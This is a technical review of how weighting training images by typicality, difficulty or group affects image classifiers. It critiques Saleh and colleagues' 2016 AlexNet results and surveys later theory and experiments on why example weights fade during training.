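Higher degrees concentrate the weight on fewer images. The most and least typical images get similar weights only if the average typicality, μ, is near the middle of the range. Suppose most training images look typical and μ is 0.8. If the least typical image possible has a weight of 1, a polynomial of degree 4 gives the most typical image a weight of only 0.104, barely more than an average image gets. The polynomial would then emphasise atypical images almost exclusively. Without the distribution of the scores, we can't tell to what extent the polynomial runs tested the idea of emphasising both ends.

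### Accuracy after training on ImageNet pictures

The table gives accuracy after ten epochs with the hinge loss. Each typicality gap is the typical accuracy minus the atypical accuracy.

| Weights | Atypical test (%) | Typical test (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.18 | 83.51 | 18.3 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 66.45 | 83.84 | 17.4 |
| Typicality | 68.58 | 79.90 | 11.3 |
| Atypicality | 70.65 | 84.07 | 13.4 |
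| Class-specific typicality | 70.84 | 81.88 | 11.0 |
| Class-specific atypicality | 68.46 | 83.40 | 14.9 |
| Logarithm of typicality | 68.28 | 83.67 | 15.4 |
| Logarithm of class-specific atypicality | 67.80 | 83.24 | 15.4 |
| Memorability | 68.33 | 83.96 | 15.6 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 69.49 | 84.42 | 14.9 |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 71.52 | 83.45 | 11.9 |
| Polynomial, degree 6 | 70.31 | 84.22 | 13.9 |
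| Internal probability | 69.53 | 85.82 | 16.3 |
| Internal entropy | 68.05 | 82.29 | 14.2 |
| Atypicality, then internal probability | 68.21 | 83.09 | 14.9 |

(The paper gives the typical accuracy for class-specific typicality as 81.88% in one table and 82.88% in another, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

All 13 non-random weightings did better on atypical images than no weights or random weights. The degree-4 polynomial did best, reducing the typicality gap from 18.3 to 11.9 points, almost entirely by raising accuracy on atypical images. Plain typicality weights reduced the gap slightly more, but more than half of their reduction came from losing 3.6 points of accuracy on typical images.

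The internal probability weights gave the highest accuracy on typical images, 85.82%. These weights equal the network's current probability for the correct category. An image with a margin just below 1, the point where hinge loss reaches zero, can have a weight of up to 0.73, while one with a margin of −3 has a weight below 0.05. Badly misclassified images, including any with wrong labels, therefore have little influence on training. This might explain the result on typical images, though Saleh and colleagues didn't test it. Using atypicality weights for the first epoch and internal probabilities afterwards worked less well than using either throughout.

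The memorability weights came from a 2015 method by Khosla and colleagues that predicts how well people will remember a picture. Using these weights raised accuracy on atypical images by 3.2 points, nearly as much as plain typicality weights did. Memorability is related to typicality, so the comparison is not fully independent. Kramer found that typical photographs tended to be more memorable, while Saleh and colleagues wrote in 2013 that abnormality helps make an image memorable. Still, the result shows that a score designed for another purpose can produce a similar gain.

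### Accuracy after training on PASCAL pictures

Saleh and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with the smaller PASCAL set. They did not report results for plain typicality, the class-specific scores or the internal scores.

| Weights | Atypical test (%) | Typical test (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.40 | 64.17 | 15.8 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 49.18 | 58.90 | 9.7 |
| Atypicality | 52.24 | 70.28 | 18.0 |
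| Logarithm of typicality | 50.80 | 68.88 | 18.1 |
| Exponential of typicality | 53.79 | 67.51 | 13.7 |
| Memorability | 49.36 | 69.60 | 20.2 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 55.44 | 73.02 | 17.6 |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 56.39 | 72.42 | 16.0 |
| Polynomial, degree 6 | 52.72 | 72.70 | 20.0 |

The degree-4 polynomial again did best on atypical images, raising accuracy from 48.40% to 56.39%. But it raised accuracy on typical images slightly more, so the gap widened from 15.8 to 16.0 points. Here the weights seem to have improved the network in general, rather than on atypical images in particular. The typical test images came from ImageNet, so the improvement may partly reflect better transfer from one collection to another.

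Random weights produced the smallest typicality gap in the table, 9.7 points, mainly by reducing accuracy on typical images. A smaller gap is therefore not an improvement in itself. Accuracy on atypical images is a better measure of whether weighting helps with them, provided that accuracy on typical images doesn't fall much.

### The choice of loss and the number of layers

Before comparing all the weightings, Saleh and colleagues used four of them to choose between the hinge loss and softmax cross-entropy. They expected the hinge loss to suit atypical images better. Such images often score highly for several categories, which makes the margin small and the hinge loss large. But cross-entropy is also large for these images, because a high score for a wrong category lowers the probability of the correct one.

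| Weights | Atypical test: hinge / softmax (%) | Typical test: hinge / softmax (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 68.58 / 63.69 | 79.90 / 77.11 |
| Atypicality | 70.64 / 66.82 | 84.07 / 80.42 |
| Class-specific typicality | 70.84 / 65.81 | 82.88 / 83.40 |
| Class-specific atypicality | 68.47 / 66.48 | 83.40 / 82.96 |

The hinge loss did better in every comparison except one of the eight, which used class-specific typicality and tested on typical images. On atypical images its advantage was between 2.0 and 5.0 points, similar to the gains from many of the weights. The researchers concluded that the hinge loss is better whatever the weights, and used it for the remaining runs. They did not report a softmax run without weights, so it's unclear from their results whether typicality weights help under the loss that most classifiers use. Three of the four weighted softmax networks did slightly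 better on atypical images than the unweighted hinge network, but those networks differ in both loss and weights.

In another test, the researchers retrained the top two or top three fully connected layers, and halved the number of features in the retrained layers below the last one. This increased the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to roughly 8 million for two layers and 23 million for three, while the training set remained at 16,153 images.

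| Weights | Atypical: one / two / three layers (%) | Typical: one / two / three layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 68.58 / 64.69 / 51.28 | 79.90 / 79.52 / 77.10 |
| Atypicality | 70.65 / 68.17 / 66.13 | 84.07 / 81.19 / 78.51 |
| Logarithm of typicality | 68.28 / 67.41 / 68.37 | 83.67 / 80.60 / 76.13 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 69.49 / 69.97 / 69.33 | 84.42 / 82.00 / 79.41 |

Accuracy on typical images fell with every added layer. Saleh and colleagues partly attribute this to overfitting, in which the network learns details of the training images that don't help with new ones. The change in layer size probably contributed too, because a layer with half as many features can't directly reuse the values that AlexNet learned from over a million images.

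Accuracy with typicality weights fell 17 points, to 51.28%, when three layers could change instead of one. Accuracy with the polynomial hardly changed. When a network can alter its features, ignoring atypical training images may lead it to discard features useful only for those images. But without an unweighted run at each depth, the drop could equally be a failure of that particular training run, and it is unclear whether any of the weights help when more than the last layer can change.

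### Opposite weights both helped

On ImageNet, atypicality weights raised accuracy on atypical images by 5.5 points, and typicality weights raised it by 3.4. With the class-specific scores, typicality weights gained more, 5.7 points against 3.3. On PASCAL, exponential typicality weights gained 5.4 points and atypicality weights 3.8. These gains don't fit the explanation that neglect of atypical images caused the errors, since we would then expect atypicality weights to help and typicality weights to do harm.

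Networks trained with either plain typicality or plain atypicality weights recognised atypical images better than one trained without weights. This is odd because the two sets of weights are exact complements. An image with a typicality weight of 0.8 has an atypicality weight of 0.2, so the two weighted losses add up to the unweighted loss. The result is possible because accuracy doesn't vary in proportion to the weights, but it makes simple explanations based on neglecting one kind of image less plausible.

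The results might still fit the idea that both extremes matter. If images in the middle have too much influence, favouring either end could help a little and favouring both could help more, as the polynomial results suggest. Or the scores may have measured typicality poorly. Saleh and colleagues had used one-class SVMs in 2013 to separate ordinary pictures from those in their abnormal set. Given one random picture of each kind, the SVMs ranked the ordinary one as more normal about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 91% for the best model in that study. The 2016 experiment used different image features, which may have worked better, but the paper reports no check of its scores against human judgement. If the scores were mostly noise, weighting by typicality or atypicality would have made some images count more than others fairly arbitrarily.

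### Weights also change the size of training steps

Image weights that are too small on average slow training down. Each step changes the network's parameters in proportion to the learning rate and the weighted gradient, so giving every image a weight of 0.5 has the same effect on the step as halving the learning rate. If training also penalises large parameters, smaller image weights make that penalty stronger relative to the loss.

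Researchers can avoid this by dividing all the weights by their average, which makes the new average 1. Saleh and colleagues do not report doing so. Their random weights averaged about 0.5, compared with 1 for the unweighted network. The averages of the typicality and atypicality weights add up to 1, so if typicality averaged 0.7, atypicality averaged 0.3. Exponential weights always average more than 1. If typicality scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the illustrative polynomials above would give average weights of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.23. The runs may therefore have differed in their effective learning rates as well as in which images they emphasised.

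Step size could explain why random weights reduced typical accuracy on PASCAL while exponential weights increased it, if the networks had not finished learning after ten epochs. It can't easily explain the whole table, because atypicality weights also averaged less than 1 but increased typical accuracy by 6 points. Shuffling each set of weights among the images would separate the effect of step size from the effect of typicality, because the average weight would stay the same. The researchers' random weights were similar to such a test, but their distribution did not match that of any of the typicality weights.

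### How much of the gain could be chance

A score near 65% on the 617 atypical images has a margin of error of about 3.8 points either way. That margin is too wide for comparing two networks on the same images, because many images are easy or hard for both. The uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how many images one network gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 123 of these, a fifth of the set. If the networks were equally good, each would be right on roughly half of them, and the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of √123 / 617, or 1.8 points.

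On that assumption, the 6.3-point gain from the degree-4 polynomial is about 3.5 standard deviations, much too large to put down to the choice of test images alone. Even if the two networks' errors were unrelated, it would be about 2.4. Plain typicality's gain of 3.4 points is less secure, at 1.9 standard deviations. The differences among the weightings are smaller still. The 13 non-random results have a standard deviation of 1.2 points around their average of 69.2%, and the limited size of the test set could account for all of that spread. (If the researchers used their newer collection of 1,001 pictures, as the identical errors in their earlier tests might suggest, these margins would be about a fifth smaller.)

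The paper also doesn't mention separate validation images for choosing the weights. Saleh and colleagues compared all 13 weightings on the test sets and recommended polynomials based on those scores. The best result in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck, so the polynomial's gain on new atypical images would probably be smaller than 6.3 points. The average gain of the 13 weightings, 4.1 points, is less affected by this selection. The same polynomial degree came first on both training sets, which is evidence in its favour, but both comparisons used the same 617 test images, so any luck in the choice of images affected both.

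Training also introduces chance, because networks usually see their images in random order and new layers start from random values. Two runs with the same settings therefore give different results. Saleh and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. According to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), a study of how scores vary over many runs, rankings based on such figures become unstable when the leading models are close together.

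Random weights changed typical accuracy on PASCAL by 5.3 points. With 8,570 test images, sampling error is only about one point either way, so the drop must come from training. If ordinary reruns varied by 5 points, a gain of 8 points in a single run would be weak evidence. Other studies have found much less variation:

- Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned networks on ImageNet with 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The best and worst runs differed by about 0.5 points.
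- *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) reports three runs of a convolutional network on PACS, a collection with several styles of picture. The standard deviation was 0.19 points on familiar styles and 1.32 on an unfamiliar one.
- Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained small networks 60,000 times for each of several durations. The standard deviation was 0.56 points after 4 epochs and 0.15 after 64.

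Jordan also found that a linear classifier with a penalty on large values varied by less than 0.01 points between runs. Its loss has a single lowest point, which every run reaches if it continues long enough. Retraining only AlexNet's last layer with the hinge loss is a problem of the same type, so a 5-point difference is hard to explain as ordinary noise in finished training. Either the runs stopped well short of the lowest point, or the random weights changed the outcome, perhaps by reducing the step size. In both cases, typicality weights could have affected accuracy for reasons unrelated to typicality.

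Still, the ImageNet result is probably more than noise. All 13 non-random weightings did better than both the unweighted and the randomly weighted network, and their average was 3.4 points above the average of those two. One unlucky baseline run couldn't produce that pattern, because the randomly weighted network was effectively a second baseline. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that some uneven weightings help, much weaker evidence that they help because of typicality, and hardly any evidence about which images should count for more.

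### The "generative hints" explanation

Saleh and colleagues suggest that typicality weights work by giving "generative hints" to a discriminative classifier. Unlike a discriminative classifier, a generative model learns which appearances are common or rare within a category. A typicality score contains a little of this information, and weighting by it passes some of that to the classifier. This explanation is consistent with both typicality and atypicality weights helping, since the two contain the same information.

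But a weight only changes how much errors on an image count during training. The network gets no information from it about how common the image's appearance is. A weight of 0.3 has the same effect whether it means "rare" or "common", so the two weightings should shift what the network learns in different directions even though they are equally informative.

The explanation also has difficulty accounting for the internal scores, which come from the discriminative classifier's own output and involve no separate estimate of how images are distributed. Weighting by internal probability still raised accuracy on atypical images by 4.4 points. If the explanation were right, more accurate density estimates should also produce larger gains and shuffled weights should produce none, but Saleh and colleagues did not test either prediction.

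### Later reports and the nearest independent test

The experiment has been cited, but no other team appears to have published a direct replication. A version appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2016 under a new title (Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman, *Incorporating Prototype Theory in Convolutional Neural Networks*), and the work also forms a chapter of a doctoral thesis (Saleh, 2017, *A novel framework for understanding atypical images*), but neither is independent confirmation. Pino and colleagues wrote in 2021 that including a typicality measure in learning can improve image classification, citing earlier work as support.

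The closest later test of emphasising both ends used difficulty instead of typicality. Zhou and Wu (2021), in *Which Samples Should be Learned First*, argued that the best weight for an image of difficulty d is

w(d) = p_opt(d) / p_tr(d)

where p_tr(d) is how common that difficulty is in the training set and p_opt(d) is how common it ideally would be. If easy images are too common, hard ones should count for more, and the reverse. Weighting both ends is right only when images of medium difficulty are too common. The formula explains how studies with different training sets can favour opposite weights.

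It doesn't readily explain why opposite weights helped on the same training set in 2016. If we replace difficulty with typicality and treat the atypical test set as the ideal mix, the formula gives more weight to atypical training images and less to typical ones. Weighting by typicality should therefore have hurt performance.

Zhou and Wu rated an image as more difficult the less probability the network gave to its correct category, and they normalised the weights. They compared weighting images at both ends of the difficulty range with ordinary training on the standard versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

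| Network and dataset | No weights (%) | Both ends (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.80 | 91.34 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 72.00 | 70.14 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.03 | 92.58 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 71.11 | 70.98 |

Weighting both ends lowered accuracy in all four cases, though by only 0.13 points in the last. It scored highest only on an object-detection training set that Zhou and Wu had filled with images of medium difficulty, with 63.25 compared with 62.71 for favouring easy images and 60.14 for favouring hard ones. They advise using it "with caution", because few real datasets have such an excess of medium-difficulty images.

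Their results make it less likely that weighting both ends is a good general rule, but don't directly contradict the 2016 findings. A picture can be atypical and still easy for a network. Zhou and Wu also measured accuracy on ordinary test images, where even the 2016 degree-4 polynomial brought no gain after training on ImageNet.

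## Later studies of when example weights change what a network learns

Saleh and colleagues stopped their training runs after ten epochs. Later researchers trained networks with example weights for hundreds of epochs and found that the weights often have a strong effect early in training and almost none by the end. Weights matter most when a classifier must misclassify some training images, because they determine which errors increase the training loss most. A large network can usually fit all its training images, so it does not have to trade errors on some images for errors on others.

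### Why weights fade

Take a training set of just two points on a line, a positive example at +1 and a negative one at −1. The classifier gives a point x the score wx + b and calls it positive if the score is above zero, so the decision boundary is at −b/w. The margin is w + b for the positive point and w − b for the negative one. The exponential loss, exp(−margin), is nearly identical to softmax cross-entropy once margins are large. If the positive point has weight a, the total is

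loss = a × exp(−(w + b)) + exp(−(w − b))

For any given w, the best b makes the two terms equal. That gives b = ln(a)/2 and

boundary = −ln(a) / (2w)

With a = 10 and w = 2, the boundary is at −0.58, well towards the negative point. But training keeps increasing w, because with the best b the loss is 2√a × exp(−w), which falls as w grows. By w = 50 the boundary is at −0.02, almost where it would be without example weighting. The weighting makes the two margins differ by ln(10), or about 2.3, whatever the value of w, so the difference shrinks relative to the margins as they grow.

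The fading is slow because each step raises w by an amount proportional to exp(−w). Reaching w = 4 takes about seven times as many steps as reaching w = 2, and halves the boundary's displacement. Halving it again takes about 55 times as many steps as reaching w = 4.

Soudry and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the training data without error, training with cross-entropy tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training point. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple reason why weights can't change this boundary. Giving a point a weight of 10 is the same as putting ten copies of it in the training set, and extra copies don't change which boundary has the largest margin.

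### Cats and dogs at 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained a CNN with five convolutional layers to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from CIFAR-10. They tried 17 weightings, ranging from counting each dog 256 times as much as each cat to the reverse. For each weighting, they did nine training runs of 1,000 epochs, each with a different random seed. They measured how often the networks output "dog" for new photographs of cats and dogs, photographs from CIFAR-10's eight other categories, and random noise.

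Early in training, the networks favoured whichever animal had the larger weight. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and the share of "dog" answers on any of the three kinds of image. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same answer, compared with 78% of random seeds under a single weighting. The answer for each weighting was already a majority vote over nine seeds, which tends to raise the first figure. Changing the weights 256-fold therefore seems to have affected the answers no more than changing the seed.

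The weights had little lasting effect even when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, because the network could still fit every image. The effect of the weights also faded in BERT, a transformer for text, which they trained to recognise paraphrases. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilise.

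L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squares of the network's adjustable numbers, restored part of the effect of the example weights. In the two-point example, such a penalty stops w from growing, so the boundary stays displaced. However, the effect of a weight of 10 then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton see no principled way to choose that strength. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the network's internal values at each step, doesn't penalise large scores, and the effect of the example weights faded as before.

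The effect of example weights also depended on batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard average and spread. In a residual network, the example weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, but the effect vanished without it. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this difference, because the network's final scores grew large in both cases.

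Subsampling also had a lasting effect. After some of the cats or dogs were removed from the training set, the network kept favouring the larger category, even when the loss was weighted to compensate. If a network fits every training picture, it must classify even a picture with a weight of 1/256 correctly, so that picture still constrains the decision boundary, whereas a deleted picture does not.

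Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment with 500 epochs, three seeds and weights from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230, the networks classified half of the test cat and dog images as dogs, regardless of the weights. L2 regularisation again preserved some of the weights' effect, and dropout did not. But when one animal was scarcer in training, weighting did not correct the imbalance even with L2 regularisation.

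All these weights applied to whole categories, whereas typicality weights differ between images of the same category. Vo came closer to this by merging cats with dogs as "animals" and cars with trucks as "vehicles", then weighting the two kinds within each group. Accuracy was about 50.3% with or without weights, which is close to chance. Vo attributes this to the variety within each group, but small CNNs normally distinguish animals from vehicles easily, so a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of weights within a category.

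### What the theory covers

The theory does apply to weights on individual images. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed that for a linear classifier on separable data, weights change the speed of training and not its destination. After t steps, the gap between the classifier's current direction and the maximum-margin one is at most roughly proportional to

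(log n + D + M) / (γ × log t)

Here n is the number of training examples, γ is the largest achievable margin, and M limits how extreme the weights may be. D measures the mismatch between the chosen weights and an ideal set concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. Training therefore converges fastest when the weights emphasise images near the boundary. A furry car that is rare but far from the boundary would get little weight, so the theory is no reason to favour images just because they are atypical.

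The result changes if no straight boundary separates the data. Xu and colleagues proved that the weights then permanently affect how the classifier handles the part of the data it can't separate, because it still has to trade some errors against others.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the argument to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their proof for linear models with squared error relies on limits to the directions in which training can move the parameters. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 1) and a target of 2, and both parameters start at zero. The example's weight alters the length of each step, but every step still changes the two parameters by equal amounts. Training can therefore end only at (1, 1), although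 (2, 0) would fit the example just as well.

With many examples, every training step is a combination of their feature vectors. If no example's features are a combination of the others', exactly one reachable set of parameters fits them all, and training reaches it with any example weights that settle at values above zero. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six handwritten digits, five 0s and a 1. Unweighted training, fixed weights and a method that adjusts the weights during training all produced the same classifier. Adding a weak L2 penalty made no difference. A penalty 100 times stronger produced three different classifiers, but none of them fitted the training data completely.

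Zhai and colleagues proved similar results for very wide neural networks, whose features hardly change during training. The theorem assumes unlimited training time. Ordinary CNNs learn their features and train for a limited time, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens in practice. The researchers acknowledge both limits.

### Losses that keep weights effective

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, and they replaced that part of the curve with one that falls like a power of the margin. In the two-point example, take a loss of 1/margin:

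loss = a/(w + b) + 1/(w − b)

The best b now makes the ratio of the two margins equal to √a, and

boundary = −(√a − 1) / (√a + 1)

With a = 10, the boundary is at −0.52 however large w becomes. The weight now sets the ratio of the margins instead of a fixed difference between them, so its effect doesn't fade as w grows.

They tested this on two tasks, training networks until they fitted every training image. The first task was to tell cats from dogs using Byrd and Lipton's CNN design, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set but equal numbers in the test set. The second was to tell fair from dark hair in 2% of the CelebA photographs, with a test set balanced across the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Standard weights were the inverse of each group's size. Exaggerated weights were these raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces, which increased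 the weight of a dog image relative to a cat image from 10:1 to about 32:1. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Task and loss | No weights (%) | Standard weights (%) | Exaggerated weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, cross-entropy | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 |
| Animals, power-law loss | 56.4 | 60.4 | 63.0 |
| Faces, cross-entropy | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Faces, power-law loss | 78.5 | 80.7 | 82.7 |

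Weights helped with the new loss but not with cross-entropy. Without weights, however, the new loss did worse than cross-entropy, and on the animals it overtook unweighted cross-entropy only when the weights were exaggerated. Statisticians usually reduce the differences between weights instead. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024), statisticians often raise weights to a power between 0 and 1, because large weights make the results unstable.

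Stopping early worked about as well as changing the loss. When Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on separate validation images, cross-entropy with standard weights reached 62.5% on the animals and 84.9% on the faces, which is higher than any figure in the table.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential shape but multiply the score inside it. For two categories, their vector-scaling loss is

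loss = ω × log( 1 + exp(ι − Δ × margin) )

where ω is an ordinary weight and each category has its own ω, ι and Δ. They proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, only Δ affects the final boundary. If Δ is 0.5 for the positive point in the two-point example and 1 for the negative one, the positive point needs twice the margin to reach the same loss, and the boundary tends to −1/3. A small Δ has a cost at the start of training, however, when it acts like a small weight and holds back the very category it should help. The added term ι can offset this.

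In Wang and colleagues' animal test, the vector-scaling loss scored 58.6% with settings from the range its inventors had recommended and 69.3% after a wider search. The power-law loss reached 67.3% after its own search, so the settings mattered more than the choice between these two losses. Both groups of researchers set their weights or factors by category or known group. A typicality score could set them for each image instead, but these experiments didn't test that.

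### The 2016 gains after one epoch and after ten

If the effect of the weights in the 2016 experiment faded during training, their advantage over unweighted training should have shrunk. Saleh and colleagues reported accuracy after the first and tenth epochs, so we can check this. The table gives the lead over the unweighted network on atypical images, in percentage points, for the weightings they tried on both training sets.

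| Weights | ImageNet: epoch 1 / epoch 10 | PASCAL: epoch 1 / epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Atypicality | 10.2 / 5.5 | 11.2 / 3.8 |
| Logarithm of typicality | 8.0 / 3.1 | 6.9 / 2.4 |
| Memorability | 8.3 / 3.2 | 10.1 / 1.0 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 2.7 / 4.3 | 11.3 / 7.0 |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 3.8 / 6.3 | 12.3 / 8.0 |
| Polynomial, degree 6 | 4.5 / 5.1 | 14.7 / 4.3 |

On PASCAL, the lead shrank for all seven non-random weightings. On ImageNet, it shrank for ten of the 13 and grew for the three polynomials, which include the best weighting. Most of the results therefore look like a fading effect.

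A shrinking lead could also mean that one network learned faster and the other caught up, and Saleh and colleagues do credit typicality weights with faster learning. On ImageNet, however, the weights sped up learning only for atypical images. After one epoch, nine of the 13 weighted networks were behind the unweighted one on typical images, and the network with plain typicality weights was behind by 9 points. The polynomials may give most images small weights, which slows training, so their growing lead could reflect a late start rather than a lasting advantage. Ten epochs are too few to tell, since Byrd and Lipton's networks sometimes needed hundreds to settle.

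Even with longer training, the effect of the 2016 weights might not fade completely. Saleh and colleagues retrained only AlexNet's last layer in their main runs, which makes the trained part a linear classifier with 4,096 features. Such a classifier can usually separate up to about 8,000 images into two categories, even if their labels are random. The 4,950 PASCAL images are well below that limit, so the effect should fade there. The 16,153 ImageNet images are above it. Real labels are much easier to fit than random ones, but some of those images may still have been impossible to separate, in which case the weights would have had a permanent effect. A network that can change all its layers has far more freedom to fit every image. The paper doesn't report training accuracy, which would help settle this.

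The hinge loss is harder to compare with the theory, most of which is about losses that never quite reach zero. In the two-point example with very small steps from w = b = 0, the weighted point reaches a margin of 1 first and stops affecting the updates. Training continues until the other point also reaches a margin of 1, which leaves the boundary exactly halfway between them, whatever the weight. The weight's effect disappears completely, and much sooner than under cross-entropy. With thousands of images, the weights could have a lasting effect, because the stopping point can depend on which images reach a margin of 1 first.

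The 2016 gains are therefore good evidence about brief fine-tuning of a last layer but weak evidence about training a whole network. Brief fine-tuning is common, so a gain limited to it could still be useful. But Saleh and colleagues attributed the typicality gap to a fault in the solution that loss minimisation finally produces, and typicality weights don't correct that fault if they work mainly by speeding up early learning.

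### Weights for the worst-served groups

Other researchers give more weight to images that the current network does poorly on. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which needs a group label for every training image, such as "landbird in front of water". After each step, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(ν × the group's loss), where ν is a small number, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two groups have equal weights and losses of 2 and 0.1, one step with ν = 0.1 changes their weights to about 0.55 and 0.45. If the network keeps getting one group wrong, that group soon makes up most of the training loss.

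Wang and colleagues compared this method with others on the CelebA task. Their training sample had 3,255 photographs, with only 33 in the smallest of the four groups defined by hair colour and gender.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 79.6 | 43.1 |
| Cross-entropy, fixed weights | 79.3 | 43.1 |
| Vector-scaling loss | 82.6 | 51.3 |
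| Power-law loss, fixed weights | 82.4 | 53.3 |
| Group DRO, cross-entropy | 84.8 | 60.4 |
| Group DRO, power-law loss | 86.7 | 66.5 |
| Cross-entropy, equal-sized groups | 82.3 | 72.1 |

Fixed weights did not improve worst-group accuracy under cross-entropy, as the theory predicts. The two figures of 43.1% also have identical standard errors, so one may be a copying mistake. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points with the same loss and without early stopping, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that all reweighting leads to the same solution. The most likely explanation is that the theorem describes idealised networks trained indefinitely, while Wang and colleagues trained a real network, ResNet-50, for a limited time. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, which preserved the effect of weights for Byrd and Lipton, but this can't fully explain the result, because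 fixed weights failed in the same network.

The highest worst-group accuracy came from discarding images until all four groups were the same size, which leaves about 130 photographs. This result's standard error is 8.6 points, compared with 1.5 to 2.9 for the other methods, so its lead over the best version of Group DRO may be due to chance. Even so, discarding 96% of the data did no obvious harm to the worst group.

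Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids the need for group labels on the training images. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second network with extra weight on the training images that the first one misclassified. The first run has to be short because a network that has fitted every training image misclassifies none of them. Choosing its length well still requires some validation images with group labels. The method by Bayat and colleagues uses a similar signal, the errors of networks that never trained on the image. Neither method measures typicality, so a typical image with the wrong label gets extra weight, while an atypical image that the first network classifies correctly does not.

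These methods do best when the groups are known and each has a clear shortcut to overcome. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and by Koh and colleagues, in which such methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training on realistic shifts, even with early stopping. Sagawa and colleagues report that, without strong regularisation, the worst-group accuracy of these methods eventually falls to the level of ordinary training. Images of oddly shaped objects rarely form such groups, because each object can be unusual in a different way.

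### Typicality as a sign of likely errors

Typicality can be useful even if it never makes a classifier more accurate. A system that can detect when its prediction is probably wrong can pass the image to a person. Failure detection aims to make this possible by ranking predictions by confidence so that the wrong ones come last. Training with cross-entropy makes this harder because it keeps pushing for larger margins, which makes the network very confident about its mistakes as well.

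*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) traces part of this overconfidence to atypical training images whose labels describe them poorly, such as a human body with a horse's head labelled "horse". The method gives each training image a typicality score t between 0 and 1. It compares the mean and variance of the image's features with 20,000 stored mean-variance pairs from images the network has classified correctly. The closer the nearest pair is, relative to the other images in the same training batch, the higher the score. The score does not depend on the image's category, so an ordinary photograph with the wrong label can count as typical.

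The method then separates the length of the network's list of scores from its direction. It rescales the list to a length of 1 and multiplies it by

M = 10 + 90 × (1 − t)

before computing the loss. Suppose there are two categories and the correct one leads by 0.1 after rescaling. For the most typical image M is 10, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.31. For the least typical M is 100, and the loss is about 0.00005. The typical image continues to pull the scores towards its label, while the atypical one is already satisfied with a slight lead. The full loss mixes this term with ordinary cross-entropy, which counts for more the less typical the image is. After training, the method takes its confidence from the direction of the scores and ignores their length.

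On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 76.43% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for ordinary training. The researchers measured failure detection by averaging the error rate over different cut-offs, from accepting only the most confident predictions to accepting all of them. This average fell from 7.3% to 6.5%. Ranking predictions at random would give about 24%, so the ordinary softmax probability already provided most of the benefit. The chance that a correct prediction received higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 86.2% to 87.1%.

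The gains were larger when the test also included images from outside the network's categories, which the system should reject. With images from the WILDS collection added, the average error fell from 32.7% to 28.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy changed by about half a percentage point or less in three CNN designs, and fell in one of them. These results don't include accuracy on atypical images of known categories, so they are no evidence that the method narrows the typicality gap.

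Atypicality-aware recalibration, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, has a related aim but is applied after a classifier has been trained. Recalibration adjusts a classifier's confidence to match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. The atypicality-aware version also accounts for how unusual the input is, since a classifier may be well calibrated on ordinary images but overconfident on unusual ones.

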